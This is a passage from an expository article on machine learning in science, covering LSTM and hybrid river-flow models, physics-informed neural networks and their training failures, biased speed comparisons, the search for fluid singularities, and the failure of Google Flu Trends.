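The first equation resembles the bucket model, where today's storage is also a fraction of yesterday's plus new input. An LSTM therefore has a helpful inductive bias for rivers, although computer scientists designed it for sequences in general. Unlike the bucket model, an LSTM has gates that change every day, and it doesn't have to conserve what it stores.

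On the 447 basins that every model covered, a version of the network had a median NSE of 0.74, compared with 0.53 and 0.31 for two conventional models that other groups had calibrated for all the basins together. The network also beat models that hydrologists had calibrated separately for each basin.

In a second paper, *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins* (2019), Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues tested the network on rivers whose flow data it had never received. They divided the 531 basins into groups, trained the network on all but one, predicted flow in the remaining group, and repeated this until every basin had served as a test. They compared the network with the Sacramento model, a conceptual model calibrated on 15 years of flow data from each river, and with the National Water Model, which the US government runs for the whole country.

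| Model | Flow data from the test river | Median NSE |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | none | 0.69 |
| Sacramento model | 15 years | 0.64 |
| National Water Model | not calibrated to each river | 0.58 |

The comparison gave the Sacramento model an advantage, which makes the network's result more impressive. However, the scores are medians, and the network did not outperform the Sacramento model on every river.

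### Why many rivers are better than one

Fifteen years of daily data from one river contains about 5,500 records but perhaps only a few dozen floods. The 531 basins provide many more independent observations, though fewer than 531 times as many, because neighbouring basins share storms. They also range from the wettest, where the air could evaporate only about a fifth of the rainfall, to the driest, where it could evaporate five times the rainfall. A flood that would be unprecedented on one river may resemble one that the network has learned from elsewhere.

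The basin facts help the network apply what it has learned to the right rivers. Without them, the median NSE of Kratzert's LSTM fell from 0.76 to 0.64, even though that experiment tested it on rivers it had also trained on.

Conceptual models, by contrast, do best when fitted to one river at a time. Many researchers have carried that habit over to machine learning, which Kratzert (2023) calls a common mistake. The review *Challenges and opportunities of ML and explainable AI in large-sample hydrology* recommends training on at least hundreds of varied basins, even for someone interested in only a small area. It also reports that LSTMs consistently beat conceptual and physics-based models in a comparison around the Great Lakes.

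The theory-based models of river flow were also easier to beat than those of weather. A conceptual model uses buckets to roughly approximate thousands of hillslopes. When a theory is this approximate and data on many similar systems are available, a data-driven model has a good chance of outperforming it.

### Flood forecasts in use

Flood warning systems now use learned river models. *How Google AI is reshaping global crisis resilience* (Matias and Brandt, 2026) reports that Google's models forecast river floods up to seven days ahead and urban flash floods up to 24 hours ahead.

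ECMWF's *AIFL* (2026) describes a global river model trained on both historical data and real weather forecasts. Using real forecasts should reduce distribution shift, because a network trained only on reconstructions of past weather would receive less accurate inputs once it began forecasting.

Unfamiliar rivers remain difficult to predict. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* (2026) reports a test on 892 gauges in which two models each trained on half the gauges and predicted the other half, up to four days ahead. The median R² (calculated like the NSE) was 0.58, but the average was only 0.32 because some stations did very badly. For floods, the average F1 score was 0.185, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. That score corresponds to about nine misses or false alarms for every flood forecast correctly, though the paper describes it as good detection.

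### Forcing the network to conserve water

Kratzert and colleagues had seen signs in 2019 that physical constraints might improve their network. Conservation of mass was the obvious one to try. In a mass-conserving LSTM, all the rain must enter some memory cell, and any water that leaves a cell must go to another cell or out of the basin.

Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, reports that such a network was no more accurate than the ordinary LSTM on US basins, though its median NSE came within 0.02 of the LSTM's.

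One explanation is that the rainfall data are biased. Suppose a basin receives 1,500 millimetres of rain a year and 1,100 of it reaches the river, but the rain gauges are all in the valley and record only 1,000. A model that conserves water can't get 1,100 millimetres of flow from 1,000 millimetres of rain, whereas an ordinary LSTM can learn that this kind of basin produces more flow than the recorded rain. The conservation law is correct, but applying it to incomplete data makes the prediction worse.

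Acuña Espinoza and colleagues found support for this explanation in a small number of rivers. They tested an LSTM and a water-conserving hybrid on 669 British basins. The LSTM had a negative NSE in 3 basins and the hybrid in 44. Of those 44 basins, 37 were also among the worst for the conceptual model on its own, which suggests faulty input data. But this can't be the main reason LSTMs beat conceptual models, because in earlier tests that Xia cites, the freedom to break the water balance accounted for only a small part of the gap.

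### Learning the parameters of a conceptual model

A less restrictive way to add theory is to keep the buckets and use a neural network to set their parameters. Hydrologists call the result a *differentiable model*. They train the network through the bucket equations, as NeuralGCM's developers did with the atmospheric equations.

*When physics gets in the way* (Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's history in hydrology. In 2021, Tsai and colleagues used it to calibrate the conceptual model HBV across a large region. They found that the parameters varied smoothly from place to place, whereas calibrating each river separately often gives neighbouring basins very different values. In 2022, Feng and colleagues made a differentiable HBV nearly as accurate as an LSTM. Such a model also estimates quantities it was never trained on, such as evaporation, which hydrologists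 can compare with satellite data.

Much of the improvement came from adding flexibility. Feng's model runs 16 copies of HBV side by side and averages them. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the network supplies 210 parameters every day. Xia cites a study in which one copy of HBV with fixed parameters had a median NSE of 0.63 and 16 copies had 0.71. Letting the network change parameters daily added only 0.018 in Feng's tests.

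### A sensible model, a bucket and a nonsense model

A network that can change the parameters every day may be able to bypass the model's physical constraints. Suppose the one-bucket model holds 100 millimetres of water and k is 50 days. If the network lowers k to 5 days for a single day, that day's outflow rises from 2 to 20 millimetres. The network can produce a flood whenever one would improve the fit, whether or not the bucket describes the basin well.

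Acuña Espinoza and colleagues tested the limits of this by connecting the same LSTM to three structures: their five-store conceptual model, a single bucket, and a deliberately unrealistic model that sends rain first into deep groundwater, then up into the soil, and then into the river. They also compared each hybrid's soil moisture with ERA5-Land, a reanalysis of land conditions.

| Structure | Median NSE, calibrated alone | Median NSE, LSTM sets parameters daily | Soil moisture correlation of the hybrid |
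|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual model | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsense model | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| None (LSTM only) | not applicable | 0.87 | not applicable |

With a network controlling each model, the single bucket did slightly better than the full conceptual model, and even the nonsense model beat the calibrated conceptual model without a network. The nonsense structure still did some harm, since its hybrid scored lowest of the three. During training, the network reduced the delays in the misplaced stores to the shortest values allowed, so water passed through them as fast as possible.

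The nonsense model matched soil moisture almost as well as the sensible one, because soil moisture depends strongly on rain and evaporation, which all the models received as inputs. Hydrologists often cite a good match with a quantity outside the training data as evidence that a hybrid's physical part works properly, but here the match was weak evidence of that.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues developed a way to measure this interference using the entropy, or variability, of the network's internal state and of the parameters it produces. If the conceptual model were perfect, the parameters would hardly need to change and the entropy would be low. On British rivers, they found that the conceptual part often added little or made the network's task harder. In some cases, the network produced parameter values that effectively switched off a store. A hybrid's accuracy is therefore weak evidence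 that its equations are right, unless researchers also check what the learned part is doing.

### Floods beyond the training data

Average accuracy matters less than extreme floods to an engineer designing a dam, and here an LSTM has a built-in limit. Its predicted flow is a weighted sum of the outputs h of its memory cells. Each output lies between −1 and 1, so for a network with 64 cells

flow = b + w₁h₁ + … + w₆₄h₆₄ ≤ b + |w₁| + … + |w₆₄|

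Once training has set the weights w and the constant b, no amount of rain can push the prediction above this ceiling.

Baste and colleagues trained LSTM networks on 196 Swiss basins and calculated that the networks' predictions had an average ceiling of 73 millimetres a day. The training data contained 66 days above that ceiling, and the largest flood reached 183 millimetres a day. The networks therefore couldn't reproduce floods they had been trained on, let alone larger ones. The 66 days made up about 0.01 per cent of the data, so the networks could do well in training while getting them wrong.

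The researchers then replaced the rain on 201 very wet days with *design storms*, the amounts that engineers expect once in 50, 100 or 300 years. The LSTMs never predicted more than 60 millimetres of flow a day, even when given 1,000 millimetres of rain a day for several days. In the three examples with the most runoff, going from the 50-year to the 300-year storm raised the rainfall by 39 per cent and the LSTM's peak flow by only 6 per cent. The peak flow of a differentiable HBV rose by 51 per cent.

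The ceiling explains only part of this, because in one-day storms many memory cells were still far from their limits. The gates were the main obstacle, because they kept most of the extra rain from entering the memory.

Larger networks and more data helped somewhat. An LSTM with 256 cells, trained on Swiss and US rivers together, predicted flows as high as 110 millimetres a day in the design storms, still below the 299 of the largest flood in its training data. Baste and colleagues think the way researchers train LSTMs is at fault, rather than the networks themselves, but the other training objectives they tried helped only partly.

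The hybrid's response is more plausible but probably not right either. Hydrologists expect runoff to rise faster than rainfall in the biggest storms, as more of the ground becomes saturated, but the hybrid's runoff rose roughly in proportion to rainfall. Nobody has observed these storms, so the experiment can't show which predictions are accurate. On the same wet days with the real rainfall, the LSTMs had a smaller error than the hybrid, 1.08 millimetres a day compared with 1.22.

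Hybrids have a smaller advantage in tests on real floods, where researchers leave the largest floods out of the training data and then try to predict them. Baste and colleagues summarise three such studies of US rivers. In the first, an LSTM beat one conceptual model on the most extreme floods and was slightly worse than another. In the second, *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025), a hybrid was slightly better than an LSTM. A hybrid also came out ahead in the third. Conserving mass alone does not seem to produce this advantage, so the structure of the buckets probably matters too.

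### A better theory catches up

The LSTM's success also gave hydrologists a benchmark for their theories. If a network can predict a river's flow well from the weather and facts about the basin, those inputs must contain the necessary information, so a theory that does worse with the same inputs must be missing something. Xia tried to find out what was missing.

Part of the answer is how a model averages over a varied basin. Suppose the soil can hold 50 millimetres of water on average, and 20 millimetres of rain falls on dry ground. A model that treats the whole basin as a single bucket holding 50 millimetres predicts no runoff. But if the capacity varies evenly from 0 to 100 millimetres across the basin, the shallowest soils overflow and the basin produces 2 millimetres of runoff. With 60 millimetres of rain, the single bucket produces 10 millimetres and the varied basin produces 18. Hydrologists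 have known about this effect since at least the 1980s, but many models include it only crudely or not at all.

Xia started with a simple conceptual model and refined it repeatedly. At each step, Xia looked for a systematic error, changed the model to account for a possible cause from the hydrological literature, and kept the change if it helped on data set aside for development. AI agents (Claude Code and Codex) wrote and tested the candidate changes within hours, under Xia's direction. The final model, CaRT⁺, has 35 parameters per basin. A neural network sets them once from the basin facts and isn't used in the daily simulation, so it can't override the physics there.

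The table gives median NSE for 2011–2019. "New" rivers are those whose flow data Xia left out of training.

| Model | Britain | US | Australia | Britain, new | US, new | Australia, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBV | 0.825 | 0.690 | 0.707 | 0.735 | 0.632 | 0.609 |
| Differentiable HBV | 0.832 | 0.713 | 0.748 | 0.739 | 0.677 | 0.677 |
| CaRT⁺ | 0.863 | 0.765 | 0.778 | 0.755 | 0.674 | 0.614 |
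| LSTM | 0.869 | 0.751 | 0.762 | 0.723 | 0.719 | 0.692 |

On rivers with flow data, CaRT⁺ roughly matches the LSTM. The Australian result is the most convincing because Xia did not use Australian data to design the model. Averaging three separately trained copies of each model gives the LSTM a lead of about 0.01 in all three countries. Still, a model built from known processes has closed most of a gap that hydrologists had struggled with for years. In the United States, the most valuable addition to the model was a better treatment of evaporation, and in Britain it was the quick release of water after rain.

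The LSTM still leads on new rivers in the United States and Australia, the same kind of test it won in 2019. The British medians favour CaRT⁺, but the typical difference on the same river is close to zero. The US gap is widest in dry basins, where all the models do poorly. In some of these basins, most of the rain evaporates or sinks underground without reaching the gauge, and this isn't evident from the basin facts. CaRT⁺ conserves water, so it predicts that the surplus flows down the river. At Castle Creek in South Dakota, it predicted 2.7 times the actual volume, compared with 1.5 times for the LSTM.

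CaRT⁺ also uses a single set of parameters for a river even when little is known about it, whereas an LSTM can predict something like the average of several possible flows. Xia imitated this by running CaRT⁺ 32 times with altered basin facts and averaging the results. With fairly large alterations, the median for new rivers rose from 0.674 to 0.704 in the United States and from 0.614 to 0.708 in Australia, about level with the LSTM. The same alterations made predictions worse on rivers with flow data, where there was no need to average over several possibilities.

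## Fluid equations: physics added to the training objective

Hydrologists lack a reliable equation for a whole river basin, but physicists have had excellent equations for moving water for nearly 200 years. The simplest way to give a neural network that knowledge is to add a penalty for violating the equations to its training objective. A network trained this way is called a *physics-informed neural network*, or PINN. PINNs are easy to formulate but surprisingly hard to train, and standard software usually solves the same equations much faster. They have done best at the narrower task of searching for special solutions that standard methods have trouble finding.

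### Partial differential equations in plain words

A differential equation relates a quantity to the rates at which it changes. A *partial* differential equation involves rates in more than one direction, usually time and space. The one-dimensional convection equation is among the simplest. It describes something carried along at a constant speed, such as dye in water flowing round a ring-shaped channel:

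∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

In this equation, u is the concentration of dye at place x and time t, and β is the speed of the water. The first term is how fast the concentration changes at a fixed place, and ∂u/∂x is how steeply it changes along the channel at one moment. If the concentration rises by 2 units per metre downstream and the water moves at 3 metres per second, the concentration at a fixed sensor falls by 6 units per second, because water with less dye keeps arriving from upstream.

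To get a single solution, we also need the starting concentration (the initial condition) and what happens at the ends of the channel (the boundary conditions). Suppose the channel has length 2π and the concentration starts as a sine wave, with u measured from its average. The solution is u = sin(x − βt), the same wave shifted a distance βt along the channel.

Most partial differential equations have no such formula. A standard solver divides space into cells and time into short steps, then computes each step from the one before.

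### A PINN for the convection equation, step by step

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, used this equation as a test because anyone can check the answer. They built the PINN as follows:

1. A small network with four layers of 50 units takes x and t as inputs and returns an estimate û of the concentration.
2. At a set of points with t = 0, the program compares û with sin x. This is the only data the network gets.
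3. At randomly chosen places and times, the program differentiates the network's output and computes the *residual*, r = ∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x. The residual is zero wherever û obeys the equation, so this step needs no measurements.
4. The two ends of the ring are the same place, so the program compares û at x = 0 with û at x = 2π.
5. An optimiser adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the total of the squared errors.

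The full loss is

L = average of (û(x, 0) − sin x)² + λ × average of r² + average of (û(0, t) − û(2π, t))²

The weight λ controls how much the equation counts compared with the data. Researchers often weight the other terms too. A low loss means only that û nearly satisfies the equation at the chosen points.

### Ninety per cent error on a moving sine wave

Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained such networks at least ten times for each speed and tried a wide range of training settings. The networks did well only when the water moved slowly. The table gives the average error as a share of the true solution. The last column shows the error after a remedy, which was to train the network at a low speed first and then raise the speed in stages.

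| Speed β | Ordinary PINN | Speed raised in stages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 90% | 2.0% |
| 40 | 96% | 5.3% |

The last column also shows that the network can represent the solution, since both columns use the same network, and that ordinary training fails to find it. *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) reports a more direct test on an equation that adds diffusion. A network trained on values of the true solution learned it, but the same network failed when the researchers replaced those values with the equation's residual.

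A small calculation shows how the loss can mislead an optimiser. Suppose the network can produce only a sine wave of height a moving at speed c. With λ = 1, the loss is

L = ½(1 − a)² + ½a²(β − c)²

The true solution has a = 1 and c = β, which gives a loss of zero. A flat line, with a = 0, satisfies the equation exactly and violates only the initial condition, so its loss is only 0.5. At β = 30, a full-height wave moving at speed 29 also has a loss of 0.5, while a stationary one has a loss of 450.

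For any wrong speed, the optimiser can therefore reduce the loss by flattening the wave. The height that minimises the loss for a motionless wave is 1/(1 + β²), which is 1/2 at β = 1 but only 1/901 at β = 30. When the wave is that flat, its speed hardly affects the loss. The gradient that would correct the speed is nearly 7,000 times smaller than at β = 1, so training nearly stalls.

A real network has more freedom than this and fails a little differently. Krishnapriyan and colleagues found that their networks could match the solution early on but not after a certain time. The initial condition is the only information about the dye, and only the residual connects it to later times. A flat concentration at those later times has a residual of zero, so the loss doesn't penalize it there. A standard solver avoids this problem because it computes each moment from the previous one.

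Krishnapriyan and colleagues also blame *ill-conditioning*, which means that the loss is far more sensitive to some errors than to others. Derivatives cause this imbalance. At β = 30, an error of height 0.01 adds at most 0.09 to the squared residual if it repeats once round the channel, but up to 225 if it repeats 50 times. They estimate that the imbalance grows as (βN)² on a grid of N points, and even faster with N for diffusion.

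Earlier work that Krishnapriyan and colleagues cite found that PINNs can also fail when the solution varies rapidly. A larger β makes it vary faster, so in one unit of time about a sixth of a wave passes a fixed point at β = 1, and nearly five waves pass it at β = 30.

Changing the weight λ did not solve the problem. A smaller weight made the loss easier to reduce, but the network's solution then did not satisfy the equation.

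### Which remedies work

Raising the speed in stages works because each solution is a good starting point for the next. The other remedy from 2021 was to train on one short stretch of time, then use the result as the initial condition for the next, much as a standard solver does. For equations combining a chemical reaction with diffusion, this reduced errors from between 51 and 96 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. It helped less with convection, where the error at β = 30 fell from 74 to 11 per cent at best.

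The most successful remedies of 2025 and 2026 change the optimiser. Consider a loss with two parameters, p² + 1,000,000q². Ordinary gradient descent has to take tiny steps to keep q under control, and with the step size that suits q best, it needs about 700,000 steps just to halve p. The Gauss–Newton method rescales every direction by its sensitivity:

change in parameters = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀr

where r lists the residuals and J records how each residual depends on each parameter. On this example it reaches the minimum in one step.

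The matrix JᵀJ has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with 10,000 parameters needs 100 million entries. That is manageable, but the same matrix for a large language model would be impossible to store. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (Wang, Bennani and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between Google DeepMind and several universities, could use the full method because its networks had at most tens of thousands of parameters. On one test equation, the method took about three hours on one graphics processor to reduce the largest residual to about 10⁻⁸, far below what the usual optimisers achieved. Training a second network on the error left by the first then reduced the residual by another five orders of magnitude.

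*Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a harder problem. Adam, the most common optimiser for neural networks, stalled at a mean squared residual of about 10⁻⁴. A newer optimiser, SS-eSOAP, reached 10⁻⁶ and needed only 15 per cent more computation per step. A slower one, SS-Broyden, then reached 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to a typical unsquared residual of 10⁻⁵. The team also used 64-bit arithmetic, adjusted the weights of the loss terms during training, and moved the test points to where the residual was large.

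Very steep solutions require further changes to training. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) found that training stalled because fitting the steep regions conflicted with fitting the centre of the solution. Normalising the gradients fixed this and brought the accuracy close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic.

### Sixty weak baselines out of 76

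A comparison with a standard solver must cover speed as well as accuracy, because the solver can also be accurate given enough time. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined claims that machine learning solves fluid equations faster. They left PINNs out of this part of their survey because researchers already knew that standard methods beat them, often by orders of magnitude. Most of the articles they examined trained a network on a standard solver's output to serve as a fast substitute for the solver.

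McGreivy and Hakim judged each comparison by two rules. First, the two methods must have equal accuracy or equal running time. A solver can always run faster on a coarser grid, and they point out that it could be orders of magnitude faster than the same solver on a fine grid. Comparing the speed of a less accurate network with that of a very precise solver is therefore meaningless. Second, the standard method must be efficient for the equation.

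They found 82 articles that compared speed, and 76 of them reported that machine learning was faster. Of those 76 comparisons, 60 (79 per cent) broke at least one rule, 14 were fair and two were doubtful. The fair comparisons tended to show smaller gains.

McGreivy and Hakim ran a stronger baseline themselves for ten articles, and it beat the network in seven. The table shows five of the ten.

| Equation | Published result for the network | Result against a stronger baseline |
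|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, two dimensions | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Navier–Stokes, two dimensions (another article) | up to 80 times faster | slightly slower |
| Convection, one dimension | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Burgers' equation, one dimension | 1,000 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, two dimensions | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

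The first row shows the most cited article in the survey. Its baseline used a grid of 64 by 64 points, but a more efficient method needed only 7 by 7 cells. A sevenfold speedup is still a real gain, but it doesn't include training time. If training takes as long as 10,000 runs of the standard solver, a network that is seven times faster starts to save time only after about 11,700 runs.

McGreivy and Hakim also found signs that researchers seldom publish negative results. In a random sample of the field's articles, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results that were clearly good or bad. Of these, 220 mentioned only good results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad results.

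They then compared the 76 winning articles with 60 randomly chosen PINN articles. They assumed the PINN authors knew their method was slower. Abstracts mentioned efficiency relative to standard solvers in 80 per cent of the winning articles and 8 per cent of the PINN articles. This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because only articles that compared speed could enter the winning group. Only seven of the PINN articles made the comparison anywhere, and five of those put it in the abstract, nearly the same rate as in the winning group. Still, readers of the other 53 would not learn how slow the method is. McGreivy and Hakim call their findings evidence rather than proof of bias.

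The survey covers articles up to April 2023. It excludes inverse problems, as well as weather and climate, where learned models have since outperformed strong physical ones.

Wang and colleagues responded to the criticism by narrowing what they use PINNs for. They cite McGreivy and Hakim, state that they are not offering PINNs as general-purpose solvers, and make no claim about speed. For some problems, Ganeshram and colleagues suggest using a *neural operator* instead, a network that learns to solve a family of equations rather than a single case. The computation spent training an operator can be spread over many uses, but the two rules of fair comparison still apply.

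### Inverse problems with few measurements

In an inverse problem, we know the form of the equation and have some measurements, and we want to find a missing quantity. For the dye, this could be the speed of the water, β. A PINN needs almost no change to solve this kind of problem. The program treats β as one more adjustable parameter, adds a term to the loss for the sensor readings, and fits β and the concentration together. A standard solver would have to run again for each trial value of β, unless someone wrote extra code to compute how the readings depend on β.

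The equation can make up for a lack of sensors, because it links the flow at one place to the flow elsewhere. In 2020, Raissi, Yazdani and Karniadakis used this idea to estimate the velocity and pressure of a fluid from images of the flow.

McGreivy and Hakim accept that PINNs have had some success with inverse problems, but say they don't appear to outperform methods that fit the unknowns on an ordinary grid, so their main advantage is convenience. The penalty can't supply information that the measurements lack. If our sensors record the whole sine wave every 0.1 time units, water moving forward at 30 gives the same readings as water moving backward at about 32.8, because the wave reaches the same place on the ring by each reading. Both motions satisfy the equation exactly, so the penalty doesn't favor either one.

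### Searching for fluids that blow up

McGreivy and Hakim recommend that the field work on challenge problems that are hard to solve with standard methods, have verifiable answers, and matter to scientists. The search for *singularities*, where a quantity such as the speed of a vortex becomes infinite, fits this description. Quanta Magazine's *Using AI, Mathematicians Find Hidden Glitches in Fluid Equations* (2026) explains that many mathematicians suspected that the Navier–Stokes equations sometimes "blow up" in this way. Proving or disproving this for three-dimensional fluids was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. The Euler equations describe the same flow without friction.

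Burgers' equation shows the basic idea. It is the convection equation with the constant speed replaced by u itself:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = 0

Fast parts of the wave catch up with slow parts ahead of them, so the wave gets steeper until its slope is infinite. Close to that moment, the wave keeps the same shape while it shrinks. If the blowup happens at t = 1, we can write

u(x, t) = (1 − t)^λ U(y), with y = x / (1 − t)^(1+λ)

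where U is the fixed shape, called a *self-similar profile*, and λ (no longer the weight in the loss) sets how it shrinks. Putting this into Burgers' equation removes time altogether:

−λU + ((1 + λ)y + U) dU/dy = 0

For λ = ½, the solution satisfies U + U³ = −y. The slope of the wave at its centre is −1/(1 − t), which is −100 at t = 0.99 and infinite at t = 1. Smooth profiles exist only for isolated values of λ, here ½, ¼, ⅙ and so on.

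The first of these is stable, so waves with slightly different starting shapes still end up following it. The others are unstable. An unstable singularity is very hard to find with an ordinary simulation because the smallest rounding error grows and pushes the fluid away from it. A PINN that solves for the profile takes no time steps, so the errors cannot grow. Solving for the profile also removes the difficulty in the convection example, since the network no longer has to carry an initial condition forward in time.

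Wang and colleagues searched for profiles in three systems simpler than the full problem. They found the following solutions:

| System | Solutions | Largest residual |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, a one-dimensional model of a fluid | stable and first unstable | about 10⁻¹³ |
| CCF | second unstable | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Flow through porous material | stable and three unstable | 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| Boussinesq, which closely matches the Euler equations with a wall | stable and three unstable | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |

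They checked each unstable solution by counting the independent ways in which a small disturbance could grow. The first unstable solution had one, the second had two, and so on, as expected from the theory. The values of λ for the Boussinesq solutions approximately followed the formula λₙ = 1 + 1/(1.4187n + 1.0863) for the n-th unstable solution, which future searches can use as a starting point.

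The penalty was only part of this success. Wang and colleagues built everything else they knew into the network, so that the optimiser had to satisfy only the equation itself. They transformed the network's inputs so that its output had the right symmetry, mapped infinite space to a finite range, and multiplied the output by a factor that made it fade at the correct rate far away. When early runs showed that some solutions vanished near the centre faster than expected, they built that in too.

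### From a small residual to a proof

A tiny residual doesn't prove that an exact solution exists nearby. *Singularity Formation* (2026), a review, describes the usual next step, which is to show that solutions starting near the approximate profile stay near it. In a simplified version, the distance e from the profile changes at the rate

de/dt = −d × e + e² + ε

where d is how strongly the equations damp small errors and ε is the residual. The distance can stay small only if ε is less than d²/4. If d is 0.01, for example, the residual must be below 0.000025. A computer can verify such conditions with *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number by a guaranteed upper and lower bound.

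Before 2025, PINNs typically had errors of about 10⁻³, too large for a proof. When Jiajie Chen and Thomas Hou proved blowup for the Euler equations with a wall, they used a profile computed by more conventional numerical methods, although a PINN had found the same kind of profile.

### What followed in 2026

The next target was a fluid in unbounded space, with no walls. In September 2026, Ganeshram and colleagues presented an approximate profile for the Euler equations in this setting. In earlier simulations, Hou's group had weakened convection, the way a fluid carries its own motion along, and had seen a singularity form at up to 30 per cent of the full strength but not at 40 per cent. Using a PINN, Ganeshram's group found profiles at every strength up to 100 per cent, so the simulations may have missed singularities at the higher strengths.

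*Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) reduced the work still needed for a proof to a large but finite list of estimates to check. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) called the profile a promising candidate that seemed numerically stable, but warned that a proof might still take enormous effort. Stability would be surprising because many researchers expected singularities in fluids without walls to be unstable.

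Language models were the first to produce the proofs. In June, Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that some people doubted how far AI could take the problem. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof, and it passed a check in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step.

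In November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reported proofs of blowup for both the Euler and the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force on the fluid. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a co-author of the DeepMind study, produced the proofs with heavy use of AI, working with Matei Coiculescu on the Euler proof. The Navier–Stokes proof starts from an approximate solution built numerically and then shows that an exact one lies nearby. PINN researchers had been following the same plan, but Tao's account doesn't mention a neural network in the numerical step. PINNs can therefore be credited with finding solutions in simpler systems, but not with settling the prize problem.

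### Models trained on many simulated systems

A PINN is trained from scratch for every new problem. Foundation models for physics instead learn from simulations of many systems, usually without being given the equations. In 2025, the research collaboration Polymathic AI released Walrus, a foundation model trained on 19 kinds of simulation, including ordinary fluids, sound waves and plasmas. It takes a few successive snapshots of a system and predicts the next one. Researchers can fine-tune it on a new system, and in its developers' tests it generally did better than earlier models of this type.

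Many systems carry material along, spread it out and reflect waves, so a network that has learned these local patterns should need fewer examples of a new system. But the network has to infer the rules from snapshots, which may not be enough to determine them. In the ring-shaped channel, snapshots 0.1 time units apart fit a speed of 30 and a speed of −32.8 equally well. Both speeds give the correct next snapshot if the interval stays the same. If we halve the interval, the wave moves forward by 1.5 at the first speed and back by about 1.6 at the second. A model can therefore predict very well in the regime it was trained on without having identified the speed.

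McGreivy and Hakim cite older learned solvers that succeeded on one equation but did worse with other parameters or on other equations. They also list stability and chaotic systems as concerns. Those solvers were much smaller than Walrus and were trained on far less varied data, so the newer models may well do better. A convincing test would exclude an entire type of equation from training, count the simulations needed for fine-tuning, and compare the fine-tuned model with an efficient standard solver at equal accuracy.

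### When a penalty term is a good choice

Adding an equation to the training objective as a penalty is useful when researchers trust the equation but don't know its solution or some of its coefficients, and no standard solver can easily handle the problem. It helps if the network is small enough to train with a powerful optimiser and if someone can check the answer independently. For an ordinary simulation with known starting conditions, a standard solver is nearly always better.

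Penalties work less well when the theory is incomplete. Suppose some of the dye breaks down, but our equation omits this. At one point, the equation implies a concentration of 1.0, while an accurate sensor reads 0.9. If the data and the equation have equal weight, the best compromise is 0.95. If the equation has nine times the weight, the best compromise is 0.99. The penalty pulls the answer away from a correct measurement, and changing the weight can't reveal what the equation is missing. An equation with a learned term for the missing process is more suitable, especially if researchers train it through a solver.

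Even when the equation is correct, training can succeed or fail depending on how researchers formulate the problem. Ganeshram and colleagues could describe their singularity as either stationary or travelling along an axis, and the two descriptions are mathematically equivalent. The stationary description often comes with an extra symmetry condition, and training failed whenever they imposed it. The travelling description let the network adjust the speed, and the network found the singularity's profile.

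## Epidemics: from search queries to equations with learned parts

Epidemiologists also have equations for how diseases spread, but the most important number in those equations depends on how people behave, which can change within days. In 2008, Google tried to estimate flu levels from search queries, without equations, but the estimates went badly wrong. Forecasters have since had more success by combining search data with official reports, letting a model learn only the unknown part of the equations, and having language models write entire forecasting programs.

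### Fifty million queries and 1,152 data points

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures arrive one to two weeks late. Google built Flu Trends to estimate the same share almost immediately.

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues (2009) described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data*. They took the 50 million most common search queries in the United States and measured how closely each one followed the CDC's figures in nine regions. With 128 weeks of data per region, they had 1,152 data points. They ranked the queries, found that the top 45 together gave the best estimates, and fitted the formula

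log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(Q / (1 − Q))

where P is the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness and Q is the share of searches that used one of the 45 queries.

The formula has only two coefficients, but the researchers also chose its 45 queries from 50 million, which gave them far more freedom to fit the data. The model did very well on the next flu season, with an average correlation of 0.97. However, that season was much like the earlier ones, so the test gave little evidence of how the model would perform in an unusual outbreak.

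In the spring of 2009, a new flu strain spread outside the normal season, and Flu Trends missed the first wave of the pandemic. Google revised the model, but Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that its later estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At one point in the winter of 2012–13, they were more than double the CDC's figures.

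A simple forecast that used only the CDC's delayed data and the time of year had an average error 36 per cent lower than that of Flu Trends. Even CDC data three weeks old gave a better estimate of current flu levels than Flu Trends did.

### Chance correlations and changing searches

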